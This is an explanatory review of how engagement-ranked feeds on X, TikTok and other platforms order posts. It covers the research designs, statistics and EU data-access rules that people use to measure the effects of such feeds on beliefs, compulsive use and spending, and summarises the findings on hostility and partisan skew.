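# Measured harms of engagement-optimised recommender systems to beliefs, self-control and spending

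## What is an engagement-optimised feed, and what counts as a harm it causes?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user of a service. The items can be posts on a social network, videos in an app, products in a shop, funds in a trading app, or adverts on almost any service. Large platforms depend on these systems because they hold far more material than anyone could look through. The systems rely mainly on engagement, the record of what users do, which includes clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Engagement ranking means ordering items mainly by how much engagement the software predicts they will get. On a social network, this produces an algorithmic feed. The older alternative is a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

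Critics of engagement ranking say that it makes politics more hostile, keeps people scrolling longer than they want and steers them into bad purchases. Each criticism involves three claims: that ranking changes what people see, that this changes what they think or do, and that the change harms them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a feed can fill with angry posts without changing its readers' opinions, and when it does change an opinion, the change may be for the better.

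### How the software orders a feed

Scoring every post on a platform in detail on every visit would take too long, so the software first picks a smaller set of candidates by a faster method. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the standard method. A model trained on past behaviour gives each user a list of numbers and each item a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products measures how well the user and item match. Items that appealed to people with similar histories tend to get a high total and go through to the next stage. According to the documentation for X, formerly Twitter, the candidates for its main feed are posts from accounts the user follows and posts from other accounts that a retrieval model finds. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walk-through of X's August 2026 code, reports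 a few thousand candidates per request, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown.

The second stage gives each candidate a score and sorts by it:

score = sum over actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The probability is the model's estimate of how likely a particular viewer is to like, reply to, share or report a post. X's model makes about sixty such predictions for each post. People at the company choose the weights to reflect how much the platform values, for example, a reply compared with a like. They can change the weights overnight without retraining the model.

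Most platforms keep their ranking weights secret. X is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). It first did so in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. In that version, a reply counted for as much as 27 reposts, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). The company soon changed the weights to 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. X published the code of a rebuilt system in January 2026, but the researchers Engadget spoke to found little in it that would help them understand the feed. X then published the working weights on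 13 August 2026, according to the Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Business Insider's reading of the code, reports that a like was still worth 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had fallen to 5 and copying a post's link counted for 20.

### A calm post and an angry one

Suppose either of two posts could appear at the top of one person's feed. One is a calm explanation of a new tax, which the viewer would probably like and move on from. The other is an angry attack on the tax's supporters, which the viewer is more likely to argue with. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are those of August 2026.

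| Action | Weight | Calm post: probability | Calm post: points | Angry post: probability | Angry post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Score | | | 0.085 | | 0.180 |

The angry post scores about twice as high as the calm one, although the viewer is two and a half times as likely to like the calm one. This ranking depends on the reply weight, and the angry post comes first only when that weight is above 1.2. Under the revised 2023 weights, with a reply at 13.5, the angry post would have scored more than three times as high as the calm one.

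Engagement ranking also uses negative weights, which the usual account leaves out. X predicts how likely the viewer is to mark a post "not interested". *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by a user, Peter Mick, gives the August weight on that action as −43.2. If the chance of a "not interested" is 0.1% for the calm post and 0.4% for the angry one, their scores drop to about 0.042 and 0.007, and the calm post now comes first. The reply weight alone therefore doesn't show whether a feed favours anger.

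The code also adjusts scores after the sum. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. Leaving "not interested" aside again, if the calm post came from such a friend and the angry one from a stranger, the calm post would rank higher, with a score of 0.160 against 0.135. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that this boost for friends cut it by an order of magnitude. His post, as quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), includes no data for that figure.

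X has kept changing the weights. After a release that followed 24 November 2026, Mick put a like at 0.708 and a "not interested" at −55.72. The newer code also contains labels that cancel the reply points of posts that fish for replies, though Mick could not confirm that they are live because one switch is missing from the public files. The weights are only half of the formula. The other half, the predicted probabilities, comes from patterns in users' behaviour, and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that such data matters much more than code. Each experiment on X therefore measured a particular version of the feed, and a result from 2023 or 2024 may not hold for today's feed.

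### Why a click can misstate what a person wants

Engagement ranking relies on the inference that users want what they click on. The click records are one weakness in this inference because, as De Pasquale and colleagues point out, people can engage only with what a system has already shown them, and items near the top attract attention regardless of merit. A model trained on these records therefore learns partly from the system's own earlier selections and rankings.

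Even perfect records would have a deeper weakness, which Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan describe in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). Their model gives each user two sets of preferences. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen and often decides whether to carry on. A reflective self judges whether the time was well spent and decides whether to open the app at all. The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, but it observes only their behaviour, which mixes the choices of both selves.

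In a simplified model, there is a probability p after each item that the impulsive self takes another without thinking, and otherwise the session ends. The average session therefore lasts 1/(1 − p) items. If each item is worth v more to the reflective self than the best other use of the time, the average session is worth v/(1 − p).

- With p = 0.5 and v = 1, the user sees 2 items and gains 2.
- With p = 0.9 and v = 0.1, the user sees 10 items and gains 1. Engagement has risen fivefold and the benefit has halved.
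- With p = 0.95 and v = −0.1, a session would run to 20 items and cost the user 2. A reflective self who foresees this stops opening the app.

A platform that tracked only session length would see the move from the first case to the second as a great success, and would then be unable to explain why people quit. The full model produces both long sessions of little value and sudden abandonment. Engagement and welfare can also rise together in the model. If a platform raises v by finding better material, people may stay longer and be glad they did. Session length alone doesn't show whether longer sessions have made people better off.

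There is some evidence of such a split on X. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts that 715 American users engaged with in autumn 2024 with the values those users professed. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media, but they were where people engaged with content that clashed with their values. This is consistent with an impulsive self that cannot leave an irritating post alone, but it doesn't prove that account, since a person may argue with an opponent and, on reflection, be glad to have done so. The reflective self can also be wrong, because people can feel guilty about harmless pleasures and can tell a survey that they want more serious news than they would ever read.

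### When a change is a harm

Researchers have looked for harm in three kinds of outcome, and each needs its own standard.

Changed beliefs include opinions on policy, beliefs about facts, and feelings towards political opponents. Persuasion is an ordinary part of politics, and a feed that changes someone's mind may leave them better informed. Factual beliefs are naturally judged by accuracy, so a feed did harm if it left people wrong more often. Opinions on taxes or immigration can't be checked that way, and the best available test is whether the person would stand by the new view after time and further information. Studies rarely run that test. Many instead measure affective polarisation, the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, call disagreement "not necessarily harmful"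 and say the problem is hostility between camps, which they link to intolerance, distrust and sometimes violence. They also acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence linking it to violence or to support for undemocratic norms. A rise in affective polarisation is therefore a warning sign, but how much damage it does is disputed.

Compulsive use is use that a person wants to reduce but fails to. The definition depends on the user's own judgement, so long hours alone do not qualify. Someone who keeps breaking their own twenty-minute limit is using compulsively, but someone who is content with watching three hours of videos a day is not. Economists and clinicians set the threshold for compulsive use differently.

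Measuring lost money requires comparing the user's purchase with a better choice that was open to them. Buying a lamp because a shop recommended it is not in itself a harm, but if the lamp cost $40 and the same lamp was available further down the page for $30, the buyer lost $10. With an investment fund, the loss might be the extra fees over an equivalent cheaper fund. With a fraudulent advert, which a ranking system may also have selected, the loss is usually the whole payment.

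### Compared with what?

The buyer of the $40 lamp might have bought it anyway, in which case the recommendation did not cause the loss. To measure what ranking caused, a researcher needs a comparison feed, meaning what the user would have seen instead. The effect is the average outcome with the ranking being studied minus the average outcome with the comparison feed, so its size and even its sign can change with the choice of comparison feed.

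A chronological feed is the most familiar comparison. It has no weights, but it isn't neutral, because it favours accounts that post often and shows all the angry posts from accounts the user follows. It also leaves out posts by strangers unless someone the user follows reposts them, so the stranger's attack on supporters of the tax in the example above would usually be missing. Moving people between the two kinds of feed therefore changes which posts are available to them as well as the order. Other researchers keep the platform's feed and rearrange it. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the control group kept the default ranking of Facebook, Reddit and X, and everyone else received one of five alternatives, each designed to favour constructive or informative posts. The experiment measures the effects of replacing the default with those alternatives, but not the effects of the default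 compared with a feed that has no engagement ranking.

### How large is an effect?

Outcomes such as hostility or well-being have no natural unit, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how far people typically are from the average. If people's ratings of the opposing party have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 s.d. is a shift of 2 points. If an outcome follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 s.d. moves the person in the middle from the 50th to the 54th percentile of the original distribution, and an effect of 0.5 s.d. moves them to the 69th. Following the psychologist Jacob Cohen, researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 s.d. small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

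By that convention nearly every effect of a feed on political attitudes is tiny, but the labels can mislead. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative feeds lowered an index of affective polarisation by about 0.03 s.d., enough to move the middle person by one percentile. One part of the index, the gap between ratings of the two parties on a 100-point scale, shrank by about 1.5 points. They note that this gap has risen by an average of 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so an effect labelled tiny still undid roughly two and a half years of growth.

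The percentage point is the usual unit for outcomes that either happen or do not, such as losing money to a fraud. A rise from 2% to 3% of users is one percentage point but also a 50% increase, and the second figure tends to appear in headlines. On a platform with 100 million users, that rise means a million more people are affected.

Every estimate also has a margin of error, usually given as a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data. A study that reports "no effect" with an interval from −0.10 to 0.10 s.d. has not ruled out an effect of 0.05, which is larger than the one Stray and colleagues detected. Averages also don't show how an effect is distributed across people. An average effect of 0.03 s.d. could mean that everyone shifted by that much, or that one person in twenty shifted by 0.6 and the rest did not shift at all.

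## How do researchers separate the effect of ranking from everything else?

Someone who already dislikes the other party tends to click on attacks on it, and the recommender system then supplies more of them. A survey of such users would find that people with angrier feeds are angrier even if the feeds had no effect, so it could not show whether the feeds were making them angrier. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, describe a loop on YouTube in which the system infers a viewer's tastes from behaviour, the tastes shift towards the recommendations, and the system then learns from the shifted tastes. They argue that researchers cannot work out this history from a measurement at a single moment.

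Statistical controls remove only some of the other influences on outcomes. A researcher can compare users of the same age, party and education, but the ranking model responds to much finer differences than a questionnaire records. Events such as elections also make posts and people angrier at the same time. Randomly assigning users to feeds solves both problems. The groups then differ on average only in their feeds, so a gap in outcomes larger than chance would produce is an effect of the feed. Such experiments are hard to run because the platform controls the feed. Researchers have worked around this in several ways, some of which change much more than the ranking.

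### Trials that change the ranking

Platforms can best isolate the effect of ranking because they can give randomly chosen accounts a different ranking and record what everyone saw and did. *Outer Limits* (2026), a paper on experiments within Reddit's interface, cites Meta's "emotional contagion" study, which altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 Facebook users. Around the 2020 US election, Meta also worked with outside academics on trials of feed ranking, reshared posts and like-minded sources.

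A platform trial can show how a particular change in ranking affected the users of that service at that time, but only for questions the company is willing to study. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, call collaborations between platforms and outside researchers rare, ad hoc and highly selective. They add that companies routinely run their own large experiments and typically do not disclose them, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the published trials resemble the rest.

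Researchers can pay users to change a feed setting without the company's help, as long as the setting exists. They randomly choose who gets paid to use the chronological feed and who gets paid to use the algorithmic one. Some version of this choice should exist on every very large platform in the European Union, because the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires these platforms to offer a recommender system that does not use profiling (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). However, a feed without profiling need not be chronological and could instead show everyone the same popular videos.

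This design compares the two feeds the company offers, so it cannot separate the effect of the order of posts from the effect of including strangers' posts. Participants also know which feed they have, and their expectations may affect their answers.

A browser extension gives researchers finer control. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used one on X in the following way:

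1. When a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension intercepted the posts and sent them to the researchers' server.
2. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence. A post with at least four of the eight counted as a target.
3. In one experiment the server pushed the target posts far down the feed. In a parallel experiment it inserted extra ones, which it took from other participants' feeds.
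4. The participant saw the rearranged feed on X's ordinary page.

The control groups installed the same extension and waited the same three seconds or so when they first opened the feed, so neither the software nor the wait could explain a difference between groups. In the final survey, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

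An extension can rearrange only the content it can access. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they borrowed posts from other participants. Stray and colleagues used an extension that fetches the first 50 to 100 posts or comments and can add new material, which gave them a wider range. Both extensions work in desktop browsers but not in phone apps, where participants may do much of their scrolling. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only through the web, and Stray and colleagues recruited people who reported doing at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop.

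Re-ranking therefore tests whether seeing more or less of a certain kind of post changes people while the rest of the platform stays the same. It doesn't measure the effect of engagement ranking as a whole, because that ranking has already selected most of the posts the extension rearranges.

### Studies that record the ranking

In an automated-account audit, researchers create accounts that differ in one respect, such as which party's videos they watch to the end, and record what the platform recommends to each. They also run pairs of identical accounts to measure how much recommendations vary by chance. Any difference beyond that comes from the platform's response to the scripted behaviour.

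Scripted accounts provide strong evidence about what a system shows, but they can't measure whether its recommendations change people's opinions or lead them to lose money. They may also behave unlike real users. An account that watches every partisan video to the end could receive a series of recommendations that few people would see. Condom-Tibau and colleagues also point out that a platform's terms of service may restrict bots and automated data collection.

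In data donation studies, users download their own activity records and give them to researchers, who can then see what people clicked and, if the platform includes it, what they saw. The researchers don't vary the ranking, so they can't tell from the records alone how much the feed shapes users' tastes and how much it reflects them. People who donate their records may also differ from those who refuse. Donated records are most useful alongside other designs, for instance to check whether real users ever behave like the scripted accounts in an audit.

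### Studies that change more than the ranking

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for some weeks. This measures the effect of a break on people willing to take one for the amount offered. Participants lose the ranking, but they also lose friends' news, private messages and adverts, and they gain free time. If they feel better afterwards, any of these changes could be the reason.

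Ranking could do more harm than a deactivation study measures. Suppose the ranked feed lowers people's happiness and contact with friends on the platform raises it by the same amount. Deactivation removes both, so it would show no effect, although a different ranking would have helped. A short break may also fail to reverse the effects of years of use.

Natural experiments use changes that happened for reasons unrelated to the study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of Facebook's spread across American college campuses, which researchers have used to study mental health. Researchers compare how students' outcomes changed at colleges that had just received Facebook with how they changed at colleges that did not yet have it. This assumes that outcomes at the two sets of colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend. If Facebook went first to colleges where students' mental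 health was already following a different trend, the estimate is wrong.

Roll-outs can cover whole communities over several years, which few trials do. But Facebook's campus roll-out began in 2004, and the company didn't launch its News Feed until September 2006, so the early comparisons measure the effect of a social network's arrival and provide little evidence about ranking. A roll-out isolates the effect of ranking only if it introduces ranking itself, as when a service replaces its chronological feed in one country before another.

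### When people do not do as assigned

In most trials, some people ignore their assignment. In an invented example, researchers offer 1,000 people money to use a chronological feed for a month and make no offer to another 1,000. The chronological feed is used by 600 people in the first group and 100 in the second. At the end, hostility towards the other party averages 49 on a 100-point scale in the first group and 50 in the second.

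The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, regardless of which feed people used. Here it is 49 − 50 = −1 point. Comparing the 700 people who used the chronological feed with the 1,300 who did not would be a mistake, because people who choose that feed differ from people who avoid it, and the groups would no longer be randomly assigned.

The offer changed the feed of only half the group, since 60% used the chronological feed with the offer and 10% without it. If the offer affected hostility only through the feed, that half must account for the whole difference:

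effect on compliers = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in uptake = −1 ÷ 0.5 = −2 points

Compliers are people who use the chronological feed if paid and would not otherwise. The calculation assumes that being paid does not affect hostility and that nobody avoids the chronological feed because of the offer. It does not cover the 40% who turned the offer down, who may be the people most attached to the algorithmic feed.

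The intention-to-treat effect describes what such an offer achieves, and the complier effect describes what the feed did to those who switched because of the offer. The complier effect is larger but no more certain, because the division also widens the margin of error. If the interval for the intention-to-treat effect runs from −2.2 to 0.2 points, the interval for the complier effect runs from about −4.4 to 0.4, and both include zero.

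### How small an effect can a trial detect?

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial has a good chance of finding, usually 80%. For two equal groups with n people in each, and no adjustment for what researchers knew about them beforehand, it is roughly:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n) s.d.

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce between the two averages. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the conventional 5% test. For the estimate to pass four times in five, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further from zero, or 2.8 in total.

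- With 600 people in each group, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.16 s.d.
- With 20,000 in each group, it is about 0.028 s.d.

The smaller trial would usually miss the effect of 0.03 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found. Reliably detecting an effect of that size takes about 17,400 people in each group, according to the simple formula. A trial needs four times as many people to halve the smallest effect it can reliably detect.

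A survey before the trial lets researchers detect smaller effects with the same number of people. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the minimum detectable effect by √(1 − r²). With r = 0.8 and 600 people per group, the minimum detectable effect falls from 0.16 to about 0.10 s.d. Feelings about political parties are fairly stable, so the reduction can be large. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people before and after, and used pilot studies to set targets of 600 participants for the experiment that reduced hostile posts and 500 for the one that added them.

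Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. With 600 people per group, an unadjusted estimate has to reach about 0.11 s.d. to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.03 s.d., every significant estimate in the right direction overstates it by a factor of nearly four or more. Readers who see only the significant results will overestimate the effects of feeds.

A trial that tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive when the treatment does nothing. Researchers can limit selective reporting by preregistering their hypotheses and planned analyses, which means publishing them before seeing the results. They can also require stronger evidence from each test or combine related questions into one index. Piccardi and colleagues adjusted their tests on emotions for the number of comparisons, and labelled their later search for the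 most influential kinds of hostile post as exploratory.

### People who leave, and hours that people misremember

Attrition is the loss of participants before a study ends. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension and 9,386 kept it for at least a week, a loss of 45%. Attrition was lower in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, where 1,256 of 1,662 qualified participants finished.

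If similar people leave each group in equal numbers, the comparison stays fair, but it describes only the people who stayed in the study. The comparison can become biased if the treatment itself causes some people to leave. For example, if the angriest users quit because their feed has become dull, the remaining group will look calmer even though nobody has calmed down. Piccardi and colleagues checked for this and found no evidence of selective attrition between conditions, though such checks can compare only the characteristics that researchers have measured.

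A stricter approach is to calculate how much dropout could have distorted the result. One common method is Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 people, and 900 finish in the control group but only 800 in the treatment group. The control group has 100 extra finishers, and nobody knows which ones they are. The researcher first removes the 100 most hostile finishers from the control group and recalculates the effect, then puts them back and removes the 100 least hostile instead. The two results are the bounds. The true effect for people who would have finished in either group lies between them, apart from sampling error, provided that the treatment didn't cause anyone to stay who would otherwise have left.

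If hostility follows a bell curve, these bounds extend about 0.21 s.d. on either side of the original estimate, wide enough to hide almost any effect of a feed on political attitudes. Even if 900 people finish in one group and 890 in the other, the bounds extend about 0.03 s.d. each way, as much as the effect Stray and colleagues reported. Trials looking for very small effects need almost equal drop-out between groups, or good reasons to think that those who left resembled those who stayed.

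Measurement error causes a different problem. Screen time is the usual example, because few people know how many minutes they spent on an app last week. Suppose each extra daily hour raised a distress score by 1 point, and the random errors in people's guesses varied as much as their real hours. A study relating distress to reported hours would then estimate a rise of only 0.5 points per hour.

Systematic errors in self-reported use can make an effect appear where none exists. Distressed people may overestimate their use because they feel bad about it, and people paid to cut down may report a cut they did not make. Logs don't rely on memory, but they can also mismeasure use. Piccardi and colleagues logged how long each participant had X open in the foreground browser tab. The average was 43.8 minutes a day, but the median was only 19.2 because a minority of heavy users pulled the average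 up. Such a log still counts time when the participant has left the room, and it misses any use on a phone.

### Experiments without the platform's permission

Independent researchers have lost much of their access to platform data. X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). This has pushed researchers towards methods that companies cannot shut off as easily.

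Researchers isolate the effect of ranking with methods such as browser extensions and mock feeds. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), for example, used altered screenshots of Reddit's popular page to test how rank influences attention. Screenshots give researchers full control over what participants see, but participants are not using their own feeds.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose running trials on open platforms, chiefly Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. A researcher could publish two feeds with different ranking rules and randomly assign consenting users to one of them. The rules would be public, so another team could repeat the trial. Researchers would control which posts appear as well as their order, which an extension on X does not fully allow.

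Results from a trial on Bluesky may not apply to other platforms, because Bluesky's users chose a smaller and more open network and can leave the experimental feed whenever they like. Such a trial could show that one ranking rule makes people more hostile than another, but not how TikTok's ranking affects its users.

Researchers who work without the company's permission still need users' consent. *Outer Limits* mentions a complaint by the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum, about researchers who had posted undisclosed AI-generated comments there without consulting the community. An extension that changes only what consenting participants see doesn't expose anyone else to the added material. *Outer Limits* acknowledges that this doesn't settle questions of deception and debriefing.

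### Data access under EU law in late 2026

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. For public data, such as posts anyone can read, they apply directly to the platform. For non-public data, the regulator in the country where the platform is established must approve them as "vetted researchers" and then requests the data for them. In 2025 that country was Ireland for 15 of the 25 services covered, according to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025). Non-public data matters more for studies of ranking because it can include what individual users were exposed to, as Klinger notes.

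Applications for non-public data opened in October 2025, and progress has been slow. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content. The deciding authority refused their application nearly four months later, on 19 February 2026, and ruled that they had failed five of seven criteria. Although they worked full time at universities, it did not accept their proof that they qualified as researchers because the documents were not in one of its official languages. They now advise applicants to treat the process as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

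Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). They had approved none by 16 September, according to a talk that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS gave that day (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Public data is easier to get, but access depends heavily on the platform. According to conference notes on Snurblog from March 2026, X rejected about three quarters of requests, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The Commission had already found that X had breached its duty to give researchers access. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that X had 90 working days from 5 December 2025 to fix this.

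Researchers who successfully applied for exposure records would learn what people saw and did, but the records would lack the random assignment needed to separate users' tastes from the influence of ranking. Platforms do hold randomised data, from tests that show different versions of a feature to random groups of users. Bruns reports that researchers have asked for this data too.

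## What does engagement ranking show more of, and how much of that do users choose?

A feed may be full of angry political posts because the ranking favours them or because the user follows angry people and clicks on what they write. Both probably contribute, and researchers have tried to measure each while holding the other fixed.

### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared engagement-ranked posts with recent ones while holding fixed the accounts that people followed. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension. It recorded the first ten posts that the engagement ranking selected for each person, and covered the page so that nobody read them in advance. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent posts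 from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all twenty or so posts in random order and rated how angry the author seemed, how the post made them feel about each political side, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

| Rating | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed (s.d.) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
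| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

These effects are not comparable with the 0.03 s.d. that Stray and colleagues found for affective polarisation, though they look large beside it. Milli and colleagues measured differences in the posts and in immediate reactions to them, using the spread of ratings in the chronological feed as the unit. A person may feel worse about the other party just after reading a post, but that feeling can fade quickly. The ratings seem sound, since the language model GPT-4 produced similar results when it judged the posts in place of the participants.

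Participants slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but they liked the ranked political posts less than the political posts in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking, even though it shows them political posts they like less.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on those answers. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the improvement came from dropping posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. A feed that people choose on reflection may therefore be more comfortable for them but no fairer.

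That conclusion depends on a pool of only twenty posts. Engagement ranking had selected about half of them, and the pool may have contained few civil posts from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, attacks on the other side fell substantially and own-side material did not increase. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey.

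Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap on X in autumn 2024, measuring values instead of emotions. The posts available from followed accounts matched users' professed values moderately well (average rank correlation 0.30), but the posts that the ranking promoted from that pool tended to conflict with those values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. On average, only Democrats' replies favoured posts that clashed with their values, so a ranking that gives replies a heavy weight could produce this pattern. The evidence for that explanation is thin, with only 961 recorded actions by 149 people.

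### Which party's posts gain

Twitter's own researchers could compare feeds on a much larger scale because the company had kept a randomly chosen group of users on the chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues published the comparison in 2022 and estimated that the ranking amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied, according to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026). But they detected no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much the ranking amplified that politician. Both results can hold if a few accounts with huge audiences make up much of a party's total reach. Their study describes Twitter before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022.

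*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) audited the feed from outside the company during the November 2022 midterm elections. The researchers created 20 automated accounts, each following one Senate candidate in a close race. Twice a day, each account followed six more people, taken either from its friends' retweets or from Twitter's "Who to follow" suggestions. Eighteen accounts produced complete data. Over three weeks, the researchers recorded about 90,000 posts from the accounts' algorithmic and chronological feeds.

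Each author had a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The algorithmic feed moved the average score of the authors it showed about 0.12 to the right. The difference between having left-leaning and right-leaning friends was 1.54, roughly thirteen times as large. On this measure, users' choice of whom to follow mattered far more than the ranking.

Two features of the design made that result more likely. The accounts never liked, clicked or replied, so the ranking had no reactions to learn from. A real user who argued with opponents might have received a very different feed. Half of the accounts also built their networks from Twitter's own suggestions, so the influence that Duskin and colleagues attributed to friends came partly from a recommender system.

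They also checked the reliability of what the accounts saw, and two reasonable measures gave opposite results. Accounts with right-leaning friends saw at least one election rumour in 28% of sessions on the algorithmic feed, compared with 14% on the chronological feed. They saw a link to an unreliable website in 27% of algorithmic sessions, compared with 92.5% of chronological ones. This second difference arose because the algorithmic feed showed far fewer links of any kind, so a count of unreliable links alone would wrongly suggest that the ranking had made the feed more reliable. The proportion of links that were unreliable was about the same on both feeds for right-leaning accounts (29% and 32%), and about twice as high on the algorithmic feed for left-leaning and neutral accounts.

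TikTok's recommender system supplies almost all of the "For You" feed. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared what it recommended to accounts of different political leanings. The researchers set up new accounts each week on 21 phones between April and November 2024. Most accounts first played up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican channels, and every account then spent six days playing whatever TikTok recommended. Of 567 attempted runs, 323 succeeded, producing about 284,000 recommendations.

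Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material favouring the other side, mostly attacks on Democrats. They saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, compared with 5.8% for anti-Republican videos on Republican accounts. Both groups saw more attacks on opponents than praise for their own party.

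Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 simulations that based recommendations on public metrics such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. None reproduced the full skew. The simulations lacked private signals such as watch time, so an ordinary engagement ranking could still have produced TikTok's skew if anti-Democratic videos held viewers longer. The training videos also came from different kinds of channels. Eight of the twelve Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. The researchers could classify only the recommendations with English transcripts, about a quarter of the total, and none of the accounts was more than about a week old.

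A finding about partisan reach can also come entirely from bad statistics, as Ibrahim and Girmay showed with data from April 2026. To test the complaint that TikTok hides one side of political disputes, they tracked 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour. When they treated the hourly readings as independent, they found a gap in reach between the two sides of the Israel/Palestine dispute that was significant at p < 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But a video's view count depends heavily on its count an hour earlier, and when they compared accounts instead of hourly readings, the gap disappeared. They also shuffled the political labels at random, so that no true gap could exist, and the hourly method still produced a significant gap 95% of the time.

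The account-level test had enough data to rule out only large differences in reach, but it did find that accounts critical of Trump or supportive of the Palestinians received more likes, shares and saves per view than accounts on the opposite sides. A randomly chosen account critical of Trump would have had higher engagement per view than a randomly chosen account from the other side about three times in four.

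### Why hostile posts rank well

Hostile posts rank well only if they attract more of the actions that the ranking predicts. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Sabet and Lin, 2025) examined 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones drew more engagement. That could be because of who makes such videos, though, and only an experiment can show whether the toxicity itself attracts people.

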